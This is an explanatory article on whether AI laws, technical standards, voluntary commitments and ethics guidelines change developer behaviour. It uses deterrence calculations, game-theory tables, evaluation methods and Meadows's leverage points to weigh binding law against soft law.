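# Do laws and ethics guidelines change how AI is developed? The evidence on their effectiveness

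## How rules reach AI developers and how their effects are measured

Rules for AI development are the laws, technical standards, company promises and ethics guidelines that set out how developers should build, test and release artificial intelligence. Most are less than ten years old. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI recommendation in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own in 2021. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and South Korea's framework law on AI began to take effect in January 2026. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which gives these dates, warns against treating the texts as interchangeable, since some are law and others are only recommendations.

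People disagree about whether laws and ethics guidelines affect how developers work. Some think only penalties change what companies do. Others put more trust in public promises and professional norms, and still others doubt that most rules of either kind have much effect. Studies can help with the factual part of this dispute if everyone is clear about which rule they mean and what would count as an effect.

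### Four kinds of rule

An ethics guideline is a published statement of principles for developers, with no penalty for ignoring it. International bodies, governments, companies and professional associations write them, and usually nobody checks whether developers follow them. Professional codes come closest to an exception. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, has a code of ethics, and its Committee on Professional Ethics judges complaints under it. Under the procedures in place in 2022, sanctions applied only to members and ranged from a letter of admonishment to a publishing ban, suspension or expulsion.

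The society does use these powers. In June 2021 its council expelled a professor of computer engineering for rigging peer review at computing conferences and barred him from its journals and conference proceedings until 2036, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM. The case concerned how researchers publish, not what anyone had built. Expulsion also does not stop a developer from keeping the same job. Because the society keeps most proceedings confidential, outsiders cannot count how often complaints about software have led to action.

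A voluntary commitment is a specific public promise that no law requires a company to make. Companies often draft these promises with the government that hosts the signing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, promised to publish safety frameworks, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. In a safety framework, a company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of risk. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The G7 group of large democracies also has a voluntary code. Companies report on their own conduct under it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

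The promises of autumn 2026 are of the same type. In September, after a White House meeting, AI executives signed an accord to "self-police", described as "morally binding" in Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI safety, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is a press release, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement". Neither is a form of law. Journalists, researchers and campaigners do most of the checking of such promises, working largely from what companies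 choose to publish. A company that breaks a promise damages its reputation, and it can also face legal consequences where a regulator can treat the broken promise as deceiving customers.

Technical standards are more detailed and describe how to carry out tasks such as assessing risk. Committees of experts write them within bodies like the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which a company can follow or drop without telling anyone. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, allows more checking because a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. A company that fails the audit loses the certificate and any customers who require one. A standard gains legal weight when a statute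 refers to it. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the matching legal duty.

Binding law is backed by the state, and breaking it can lead to a penalty, an order or a lawsuit. Legislatures and ministries write the law, and regulators and courts check compliance. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compared European, American and Chinese frameworks with one from the engineering association IEEE, looking for five means of enforcement: fines, injunctions, audits, certification and control over market access.

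Many of the bodies that govern AI were set up for other purposes. The survey *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with a role in governing AI across twenty countries and other jurisdictions. Governments had created 31 of them for that purpose, 84 were existing bodies that had since acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 did work that involved AI without such a mandate. Binding rules can also be scarce. Only two of the UK's sixteen AI instruments in the survey were hard law, and both covered only particular sectors.

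Some of a law's duties may not apply yet, even when the law is in force. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* reports that the EU has deferred the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI in certain regulated products to August 2028. The four kinds of rules also influence one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Act uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. A recommendation that courts cannot enforce therefore helped determine which systems the Act covers.

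### Where in a system a rule acts

Rules can be classified by which part of an industry they affect, as well as by who stands behind them. The American systems analyst Donella Meadows provided a vocabulary for this in a 1997 essay, which Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted in 2015. She listed nine leverage points, places in a system where a small change can produce a large one. Her later version has twelve, with separate entries for buffers and delays and a new one at the top. The table paraphrases the definitions in *The Public Health 12 framework*, which adapts her list for health policy. Meadows counted down from the weakest point to the strongest, but that ranking is her argument and not part of the definitions.

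| No. | Leverage point | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Parameters | Numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards |
| 11 | Buffers | The size of a stabilising reserve compared with what flows through it |
| 10 | Stocks and flows | Physical layout, such as roads and pipes |
| 9 | Delays | How slowly a response comes, compared with how fast things change |
| 8 | Balancing feedback | Loops that correct a deviation, as a thermostat does |
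| 7 | Reinforcing feedback | Loops that feed on themselves, as compound interest does |
| 6 | Information flows | Who has access to which information |
| 5 | Rules | Incentives, punishments and constraints |
| 4 | Self-organisation | The power to add to or change the system's structure |
| 3 | Goals | The purpose or function of the system |
| 2 | Paradigms | The mindset from which goals and rules arise |
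| 1 | Transcending paradigms | The ability to step outside any one mindset |

The four of these that matter most for AI rules are parameters, information flows, rules and goals. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A dye works releases 100 kilograms of waste into a river each day, and the town charges it €5 per kilogram.

A parameter is a number that someone can adjust without changing the structure around it. Suppose the town raises the charge to €6 a kilogram. The works now pays €600 a day instead of €500, but treating the waste would cost €8 a kilogram, so the manager keeps paying and the river stays just as polluted. At €9, the manager would build a treatment plant. Meadows recognized that a number can cross into a range that triggers a change higher on her list, as it does here, but she thought such critical numbers were rarer than people suppose.

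A change in information flows gives people information they lacked. The town could leave the charge alone and make the works post each day's discharge on a board by the bridge. Anglers and customers would then learn what only the manager had known, and some would complain. Meadows's real example was a 1986 American requirement that factories publicly report their hazardous air pollution. It set no limits or fines, and she wrote that emissions had fallen 40 percent by 1990. She also imagined a law requiring every company to place its water intake just downstream of its own outflow pipe, so that a polluter would be the first affected by its own discharge.

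For Meadows, rules set what people in the system may do and what happens if they do otherwise. For example, the town could ban untreated discharge and close the works if it discharges anyway. She counted laws, punishments, incentives and informal social agreements as rules, each weaker than the one before, so an ethics guideline can also count as one of the weaker rules.

The goal is what the system as a whole is directed towards, whatever its stated purpose. If the ban covers only a list of named chemicals, a manager who runs the works for profit will look for an unlisted substitute, even one that kills just as many fish. If the townspeople bought the works and ran it to make dye while keeping the river fit to fish in, their manager would have a reason to reject the substitute, although no rule forbids it. A new mission statement would not change the goal if the works still cut its waste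 only when fined.

A legislature could make all four changes in a single act, so a law can act at more than one level of the list. The EU AI Act does. Its fines are parameters, and so is the amount of computing power above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data changes information flows, and its ban on certain uses, such as social scoring, is a rule in Meadows's sense. Voluntary texts can also act at different levels. The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks has no legal force, but it acts on information flows, which Meadows ranks six places above parameters such as fines.

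### From text to outcome

A rule at any level takes effect through several steps. Suppose a law requires developers to check, before releasing a chatbot, whether it could help someone make a weapon. Each company responds by writing an assessment, but practice changes only if engineers test the model seriously and fix or hold back one that fails. Those changes must then lead to the outcome lawmakers wanted, which is fewer people getting dangerous help. Evaluators lay out these steps before they measure anything. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluating policy, describes a "Theory of Change" that runs from inputs through outputs and outcomes to impact, with the assumptions behind each step written down.

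The chain from a rule to its intended effect can break in two places. Organisational researchers call these breaks decoupling, and *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. The first is paper compliance, in which a company produces the documents a rule asks for without changing the practice the rule was meant to change. For example, the company files its assessment and releases the model it was going to release anyway. In the second, the company does what the rule requires, but this does not achieve the rule's purpose, as when a dye works installs and runs the filter the law requires but the filter catches the wrong chemical.

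Bromley and Powell argued that researchers had overlooked the second gap, although it had become more common and consequential than the first. They expected it to make organisations more complicated and keep them in permanent reform, often drawing resources away from their core goals. This is a concern for AI because nobody yet knows how well many of the required tests predict harm. A company could follow its safety framework fully and still rely on tests that predict harm poorly.

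Evidence about one link in the chain from rules to outcomes does not establish the next. If a study finds that fifteen of sixteen companies published a framework, it shows that the documents exist, but not that practice changed. Interviews in which engineers describe delaying a release would be evidence about practice, but would not show whether the delay prevented harm. Evidence about a later link does not establish an earlier one either, since harm may fall because customers became more careful. An engineer may also act on a guideline without recording it, and a search of company documents would then miss the effect. If outcomes do not change, it matters whether companies followed the rule, because a sound rule that they ignored needs enforcement, while a rule that they followed without effect needs rewriting.

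### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the rule at the same time, so researchers estimate the counterfactual from a comparison group, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains.

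A hypothetical law requires AI companies to have outsiders test each model before release. It covers ten companies, and ten similar companies operate where it does not apply.

| Companies using outside testers | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten under the law | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Ten outside it | 2 | 6 | +4 |

Eight of the ten companies covered by the law test their systems, so a compliance count gives a rate of 80 percent. That figure is correct and useful to a regulator deciding which companies to visit, but it greatly overstates the law's effect. Two of the eight tested before the law existed. The change among companies the law doesn't cover suggests that another four would have started anyway, perhaps because large customers had begun to ask for testing. The estimated effect is (8 − 2) − (6 − 2) = 2 companies.

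That subtraction is a before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Without a control group, the estimated effect of the law would have been six companies. Meadows's figure of a 40 percent fall in emissions also lacks a control group, so it does not separate the effect of publicity from that of cleaner technology, plant closures or other regulation.

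Voluntary commitments are especially prone to this error because companies choose whether to sign, and those most likely to sign already planned to do what the text asks. Any difference between signers and non-signers therefore reflects how the companies already differed as much as the effect of signing.

A randomised trial removes that problem. The researcher decides at random which participants get the rule, so the groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* places random assignment among the strong designs for attributing a change to a policy, along with comparisons against a well-matched group. Researchers can give an ethics code to half of a group of programmers and set them all the same task, but a legislature is unlikely to choose at random which companies a law covers. Programmers may also decide differently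 in an hour's exercise than they would at work, with a deadline and a manager.

Researchers running a trial must also choose whether to measure a code's average effect on everyone who received it or only on those who read it. The effect on all recipients can be near zero even when the effect on readers is large, because it includes people who never opened the code. A government deciding whether to issue a code needs to know the effect on all recipients.

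AI laws are hard to evaluate with any of these methods. The UK government's guidance lists conditions that make comparison with a control group harder, and several apply here: a launch everywhere at once, a rule that changes over time, a system that keeps changing, and small samples. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a study can easily miss a real effect or mistake chance for one. The law may also affect the control group. If a company changes its testing worldwide to satisfy European law, its American operations change too, and comparing the two shows no effect. Companies preparing for duties that start in December 2027 may also change their practice well before then, so that the "before" measurement already includes part of the law's influence. A simple comparison can therefore understate a rule's effect as well as overstate it.

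When there is no control group, evaluators try to trace the steps between a rule and a developer's decision. They look for evidence at each step, such as an internal message showing that a company delayed a release because of a legal deadline, and try to rule out other explanations. This method can show that a rule contributed to a decision, but it seldom produces an estimate of how large the effect was.

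## The case for binding law and the case for voluntary commitments

Supporters of binding law and supporters of voluntary commitments want much the same behaviour from AI developers, such as testing a model seriously before releasing it and holding it back if it fails. They disagree about what would make a company do this when it is expensive. Supporters of law think the state has to make skipping the tests cost more than running them. Supporters of voluntary commitments doubt that the state knows which tests to demand. They expect reputation, professional norms and pressure from customers and insurers to produce much of this behaviour, and sooner than law would.

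### What a penalty has to outweigh

The argument for penalties rests on the economic theory of deterrence. Jeremy Bentham set out an early version in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968 with *Crime and Punishment*, which doesn't assume that people will obey the law. In this theory, a company complies with a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the cost of complying. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) defines the expected penalty as roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100.

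A hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. A law requires it to run safety tests that would delay its next release by two weeks, costing it $20 million in profit. If it skips the tests, there is a 5 percent chance that the regulator finds out and imposes the maximum penalty. The table compares a maximum of $1 million with a maximum of 3 percent of turnover (total revenue).

| | $1 million cap | 3% of turnover |
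|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $600 million |
| Expected penalty at a 5% chance of detection | $50,000 | $30 million |
| Cost of delaying the release | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cheaper choice | Skip the tests | Run the tests |
| Chance of detection at which the two choices cost the same | None | 3.3% |

Under the $1 million cap, the expected penalty is about 80 seconds of the company's revenue, so a company that cares only about profit releases early. More inspectors would not change this, because a company certain to be caught would still pay only $1 million. Under the turnover-based penalty, delaying is cheaper than releasing early, but not by much. If the delay cost $100 million, the regulator would have to catch one offender in six for the expected penalty to match that cost.

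Lawmakers have used both fixed caps and fines tied to turnover. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, caps fines at $1 million. The bill originally allowed $10 million, and its sponsors accepted the lower figure to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes turnover-based penalties for AI developers because a fixed sum is hard to calibrate for them.

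A fine also makes the breach public, and the company can lose customers as a result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes this loss in the calculation, so that a company complies when compliance costs less than the sum of the fine and the reputational loss, multiplied by the chance of punishment. In its example, based on India's data protection law, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion. A 3 percent chance of punishment is then enough to make a company comply, and the paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

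That conclusion holds only where the fine is large. For the developer whose fine is capped at $1 million, with a 5 percent chance of detection, the delay would be worthwhile only if detection also caused a reputational loss of more than $399 million. A law with so small a penalty depends on publicity almost as much as a voluntary commitment does.

In *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the standard rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. At a 5 percent chance, the fine is twenty times the harm. No company could pay that after a catastrophe, but the state can instead punish the dangerous act itself, whether or not harm follows. Suppose that skipping the tests carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so with a 5 percent chance of detection the fine is $2 billion, which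 the developer could pay. If the state waited for the disaster, it would have to collect $100 billion, five times the company's annual revenue. By this standard, even the 3 percent penalty, at $600 million, is too small.

Regulators have other sanctions besides fines. *AI Model Registries* recommends court orders as the main way to enforce registration, with fines as a further option. If a company skipped tests to win sales, an order to withdraw the model would take those sales away. If developers needed approval for every new model, they would also have to consider how their conduct might affect their next application. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI developers with drug companies, which need a steady stream of new approvals to stay profitable and so have good reason to behave well in front of the regulator. Frontier models lose their lead within about a year, so their developers would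 face the same pressure.

### Why a company might want its rivals bound

The deterrence calculation leaves out competition, which makes precautions more expensive because a company that stops to test may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described this as a collective action problem. Every company would be better off if all of them took precautions, but each expects to gain by taking fewer.

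A hypothetical market with two firms shows how this happens. Firms A and B, each the size of the developer above, are about to release similar models. Two weeks of tests would cost each firm $20 million, as before. The tests make an accident less likely, and because an accident at either firm would frighten customers away from both, each firm's tests are worth $15 million to itself and $15 million to its rival. If only one firm tests, it loses $30 million of business to the other. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, compared with a market where neither firm tests.

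| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gains 10, B gains 10 | A loses 35, B gains 45 |
| **A skips the tests** | A gains 45, B loses 35 | Both get 0 |

Firm A does better by skipping the tests whether or not Firm B runs them. If B tests, A gains $45 million by skipping and only $10 million by testing. If B skips, A loses $35 million by testing and nothing by skipping. B is in the same position, so both firms skip the tests, even though each would gain $10 million if both ran them. Each firm would therefore accept a requirement to test if it also applied to its rival.

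If the firms only exchange promises, each still gains $35 million by breaking its word. A law removes that gain if the expected penalty is more than $35 million. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the 3 percent penalty gives an expected penalty of $30 million, which is slightly too low. A 6 percent chance of detection raises it to $36 million, and both firms test. So a law that applies equally to everyone can fail if the regulator catches too few offenders.

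Most of the gain from skipping the tests comes from the $30 million of business that the slower firm loses. Without that loss, a firm would gain only $5 million by skipping them, and a small fine or some bad publicity could be enough to make both firms test. The argument for law therefore depends heavily on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage of being first may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter. They presented their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, not a forecast.

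They also considered why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market pressure had together raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. AI companies face the same pressures in weaker form.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled how long three developers would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on the share of computing power each puts into research. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September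 2026 makes no difference to speed in the model, because it provides for safety audits but each developer still gains as much from going faster.

Gan's figures illustrate the argument and do not measure a real race. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at an assumed intensity. The model can therefore show how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether competition is that strong.

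Some AI companies have made the competition argument themselves. OpenAI's Charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes. In 2018, Microsoft called for regulation that would make every company invest in safeguards for facial recognition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which requires practices that several developers already followed. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) argues that companies can no longer quietly abandon those practices "as competition intensifies". Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support the law, because it had had a public safety policy since 2023 and compliance probably cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

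### The case for soft law

Academics use "soft law" to mean texts that set substantive expectations but that governments do not directly enforce (Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael, 2021). The term covers ethics guidelines, voluntary commitments and most technical standards. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is one of the main advocates of using soft law to govern AI. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours limited government, funded an Arizona State project on the subject.

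Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defended soft law only as a "second best" solution and called its lack of enforcement an "Achilles' heel". He argued that governments would not produce comprehensive AI law for some time, and that something had to fill the gap.

The most obvious advantage of voluntary commitments is speed, because a company or a standards committee can adopt and revise them without going through a legislature or a formal rulemaking process. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU enacted it in 2024. Between those dates, ChatGPT was released, and the public began using a kind of system that had received little attention when the drafting began. Sometimes no law is passed at all. Marchant recalled, in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), that people had insisted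 fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to it.

Even a faster legislature would need to know what to require. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls government's lack of this knowledge a "technical deficit." Drug regulators can draw on centuries of methods for predicting how a medicine will behave in the body, but nobody has comparable methods for general-purpose AI models, which people can use in ways the models' own engineers never tested. Those engineers have direct access to the model and can change a test when they learn that it misses something. If a regulator writes a poor test into law, every company may have to keep running it for years.

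Soft law may also influence the engineers and researchers who often decide how carefully to run a test, whereas a fine falls on the company. If colleagues come to regard releasing an untested model as bad work, an engineer has a reason to object even when no regulator would find out. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on AI regulation, says voluntary codes can shape an organisation's culture and have meaningful effects on practice. In a well-known precedent from biology, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering research.

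Reputation gives companies a financial reason to behave well. Customers who prefer safe products will pay less for a dangerous one, and a company with a record of accidents will have more trouble selling its products. This works only if customers can tell which products are safe, and Askell and colleagues doubted that most buyers of AI could. A promise to publish test results can help if readers can understand what the results mean.

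Frontier developers have spent more on safety infrastructure than any law required, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) acknowledges, although it rates the accountability of their voluntary commitments as "failing". The extra spending counts against the view that only penalties matter. But the commitments may not have caused it, since companies also need reliable products and may have hoped to head off legislation.

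Finally, governments can use soft law to try out a rule before making it binding. *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, from the British legal research institute BIICL, traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. Several people interviewed for Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* valued the 2023 commitments because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. If a practice proves useless, a company can drop it without waiting for a legislature to repeal a law.

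### How each side answers the other

Marchant argues that other organisations can enforce soft law when the state does not, in reply to the objection that companies can ignore it. Leading journals refuse stem-cell papers from researchers who cannot show that they followed the agreed standards, which gives scientists a strong reason to follow them. Insurers can make a risk-management programme a condition of cover, and business customers can insist on certification. Courts may hold a company liable for harm if it departed from principles that its industry had accepted.

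In the two-firm example, a large customer could have the same effect as a regulator. If skipping the tests cost a firm a contract worth more than $35 million, it would run them. Companies can also reduce the risk that only one of them takes care. Askell and colleagues listed high trust and having little to lose if a rival cheats among the conditions that help companies cooperate, and suggested opening more of AI development to outside oversight. A firm that can see its rival testing has less reason to fear that it will lose business by testing too.

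Much existing soft law has no such support. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 AI soft-law programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. Many also overlap or compete. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards, and with so many available, a company can easily choose an undemanding one. The stem-cell method also may not work as well for frontier developers, because they can sell a model without publishing a paper or applying for a grant.

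The threat of legislation can make companies take soft law more seriously. Marchant observed that companies often follow government guidelines to avoid formal regulation, which could cost them more. The September 2026 accord may be an example. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that it commits the signatories to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. But voluntary rules can also weaken the threat of legislation. The 2021 primer notes that organisations have often used their internal guidance to argue that law is unnecessary. Hadfield and Clark quote Google as writing in 2019 that self-regulation and co-regulation had been "largely successful at curbing inopportune AI use".

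The hardest objection to binding law is that regulators may not know what good testing looks like, and so may penalise the wrong thing. Supporters of law reply that a legislature can leave the choice of tests to the company. Under management-based regulation, a company uses its engineers' technical knowledge to write its own risk plan, and the state penalises it if it fails to write or follow one. SB 53 takes this form and sets no particular standard for what the plan must contain. Hadfield and Clark proposed a more elaborate solution, in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods.

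Critics answer that a company writing its own safety plan can write an easy one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to rules on how people use AI on the grounds that more paperwork does not settle what responsible deployment is in a given setting. The same could be true of safety plans. The framework still insists that developers must bear some of the cost of the harm they do to others, but it disagrees with how governments would achieve this.

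A national law can also push development abroad. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that strict rules in one country may move the danger elsewhere without reducing it, because a software business relocates more easily than a factory. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by covering any system that a company sells or puts into service in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company that moves its laboratory abroad must still comply unless it also gives up its European customers. The Act does less to address the danger from a company that develops a dangerous model abroad and keeps it for its own use.

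Law can also go too far. In simplified models of an AI race, players choose each round whether to take safety precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a player who skips them may be found out and then earns nothing for that round. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that in some races players skip precautions even though society would be better off if everyone took them, so regulation is needed. In certain short races, though, punishing everyone who skips precautions makes society worse off because it suppresses useful innovation. Supporters of law can propose limiting the strictest duties to the largest developers, as California did, but company size is only a rough guide to which precautions are worth taking.

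Given these replies, the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) suggests that soft law works best when the gains from cooperation outweigh the temptation to cheat, so that agreements enforce themselves. A common format for reporting incidents may meet that condition, since every company benefits from using the same format as the others, but a two-week delay that loses customers to a rival does not. Marchant similarly conceded that guidelines are harder to sustain when following them would hurt a company's profits. The case for soft law is therefore good for cheap precautions, while the case for binding law is stronger in principle for expensive ones, provided that the regulator can detect a breach and knows enough to recognise one.

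### Where the two sides predict different things

One remaining factual question is whether companies keep their promises under competition. If the two-firm table describes the industry well, a company will weaken or reinterpret a promise when keeping it would let a rival get ahead. If Marchant is right about indirect enforcement, promises should last longer where a customer or an insurer would punish a breach. Promises that are easy to keep are poor evidence for either view. Useful evidence comes from cases where a competitor had released a similar model, or was about to, and the company had to choose between its promise and its place in the market. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expected that voluntary testing would eventually be insufficient and told Transformer that "we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

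The case for binding law depends on the claim that penalties change what engineers do. If they do, companies covered by a new law should add tests, delay some releases or fix faults they would otherwise have left alone. Critics predict that companies will only complete the required paperwork.

Some effects of a law would be hard to see even if it worked. Much of the plan Anthropic published for SB 53 describes practices it had followed for years, so comparing its testing just before and just after the law took effect might show almost no change. If the law's benefit is that Anthropic cannot drop those practices later, researchers can observe that benefit only when competition gives the company a reason to drop them.

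## Two arguments that most AI rules achieve little

Two groups of writers doubt that most existing rules change what AI developers do. Both point out that a company can adjust to a rule and keep pursuing the same goals. Systems thinkers who follow Donella Meadows therefore want governments to try to change those goals, while sceptics of regulation want governments to write fewer rules, or to wait until they know what the rules should contain.

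### Why a system absorbs a change in numbers

Meadows's explanation begins with feedback. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets colder than the thermostat's setting. If someone opens a window slightly, the heating runs longer and the room returns to the set temperature. Opening every window in winter would overwhelm the heating, but the thermostat cancels out small disturbances because its setting has not changed.

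She thought that most changes to taxes, budgets and standards have just as little lasting effect on how an organisation behaves. In the essay that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, she compared these numbers to taps, which change how fast water flows in or out but leave the plumbing the same. Replacing the people who turn the taps makes little difference if the new people have the same information, rules and goals. She guessed that people give 95 percent of their attention to numbers.

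This could happen with a safety rule. A hypothetical AI developer has 400 hours of engineers' time for safety tests before each release, and it wants to release on the same day as its rival. A regulator requires 100 tests, so each test gets four hours. When the regulator raises the requirement to 200, the company gives each test two hours and still releases on time, so the engineers spend no more time looking for faults than before. If the regulator then sets a minimum of four hours per test, the company can give the extra work to less experienced staff. Each new requirement rules out one way of saving time, but the company still wants to match its rival's release date and so has a reason to look for another.

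Now suppose the company's owners care most about releasing a model without serious faults, even if the rival releases first. The engineers would ask for more time when they needed it and drop tests that never found anything, and no regulator would have to set the number of tests. Meadows ranked goals so high because people set budgets, deadlines and internal rules to serve a goal, and they change or work around any that get in its way.

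Meadows thought a company's goal was to grow and to gain more control over its customers, suppliers and regulators, with profit needed only to survive. She did not expect companies to give up this goal voluntarily, and thought a goal of the wider system, such as keeping a market competitive, had to override it. On this view, a safety-minded mission statement at one AI company achieves little if investors and customers still reward whichever company releases first.

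Beliefs can make a rule ineffective in the same way. Meadows's teacher Jay Forrester, who taught systems analysis at MIT, used to say that it doesn't matter how a country writes its tax law. In his view, people share an idea of what a fair tax burden is, and they push the actual burden towards it through exemptions, deductions and cheating.

### Shallow and deep changes

The sustainability researcher David Abson and colleagues sorted Meadows's twelve leverage points into four groups of three in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (2017). They call changes to a system's parameters and feedbacks shallow, and changes to its design and intent deep. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* gives examples from conservation. A government that protects more land changes a parameter, and one that gives other species a right to persist changes the design. The intent changes only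 if people come to respect nature instead of exploiting it.

In *Five Ps*, Nabavi and Browne (2022) applied these groups to AI under new names. Four of the Ps are places to intervene. The fifth is the problem itself, included because the way people frame a problem affects where they look for a solution. If a model misclassifies people, for example, engineers can adjust it or ask why anyone wanted to classify those people. The table shows how the two schemes match, using the paper's example of a social media company whose platform spreads misinformation.

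| Abson's group | What it covers | Name in the Five Ps | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Numbers, buffers, physical layout | Parameter | Adjust its algorithms |
| Feedbacks | Delays and feedback loops | Process | Train its developers and make its teams more diverse |
| Design | Information flows, rules, self-organisation | Pathway | Set up an ethics review board |
| Intent | Goals and mindsets | Purpose | Aim for social cohesion instead of engagement |

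Nabavi and Browne argue that most work on responsible AI stays in the top two rows. If the company makes money by keeping people engaged, its adjusted algorithms will still reward inflammatory posts, because those posts keep people engaged. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not count how many initiatives fall into each row. They also concede that a company is unlikely to support a change that could reduce its revenue, so it is unclear who would make the change they consider most powerful.

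Some laws count as deep in this scheme, since bans and duties to publish test results both belong to design. The argument applies to laws that mostly set numbers and to engineering fixes that leave a company's business model unchanged.

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), Hugo Roger Paz, a researcher at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, objects to laws that sort AI systems by risk and place heavier duties on the riskier ones, as the EU AI Act does. Paz argues that such a law works as intended only if companies leave their systems in the category where the regulator placed them. A company can instead split a high-risk system into parts that each escape the heavier duties, or leave the risky step to a customer. Compliance then rises, but the harm moves to where fewer people are watching for it.

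Paz still wants governments to regulate AI, but he wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention in a system that will react to it. They would first map the companies and customers involved and simulate how each might respond. After the rule took effect, they would watch what happened and revise it. In the testing example, a regulator who had simulated the company's response would have predicted the two-hour tests.

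In a companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), Paz draws on research into students who drop out of engineering degrees. A student who misses one required course may be unable to take the courses that depend on it, so a small setback can cause a long delay. Paz argues that support for individual students often achieves less than hoped because the curriculum keeps causing these delays. He argues that AI companies adapt to regulation much as students adapt to a curriculum.

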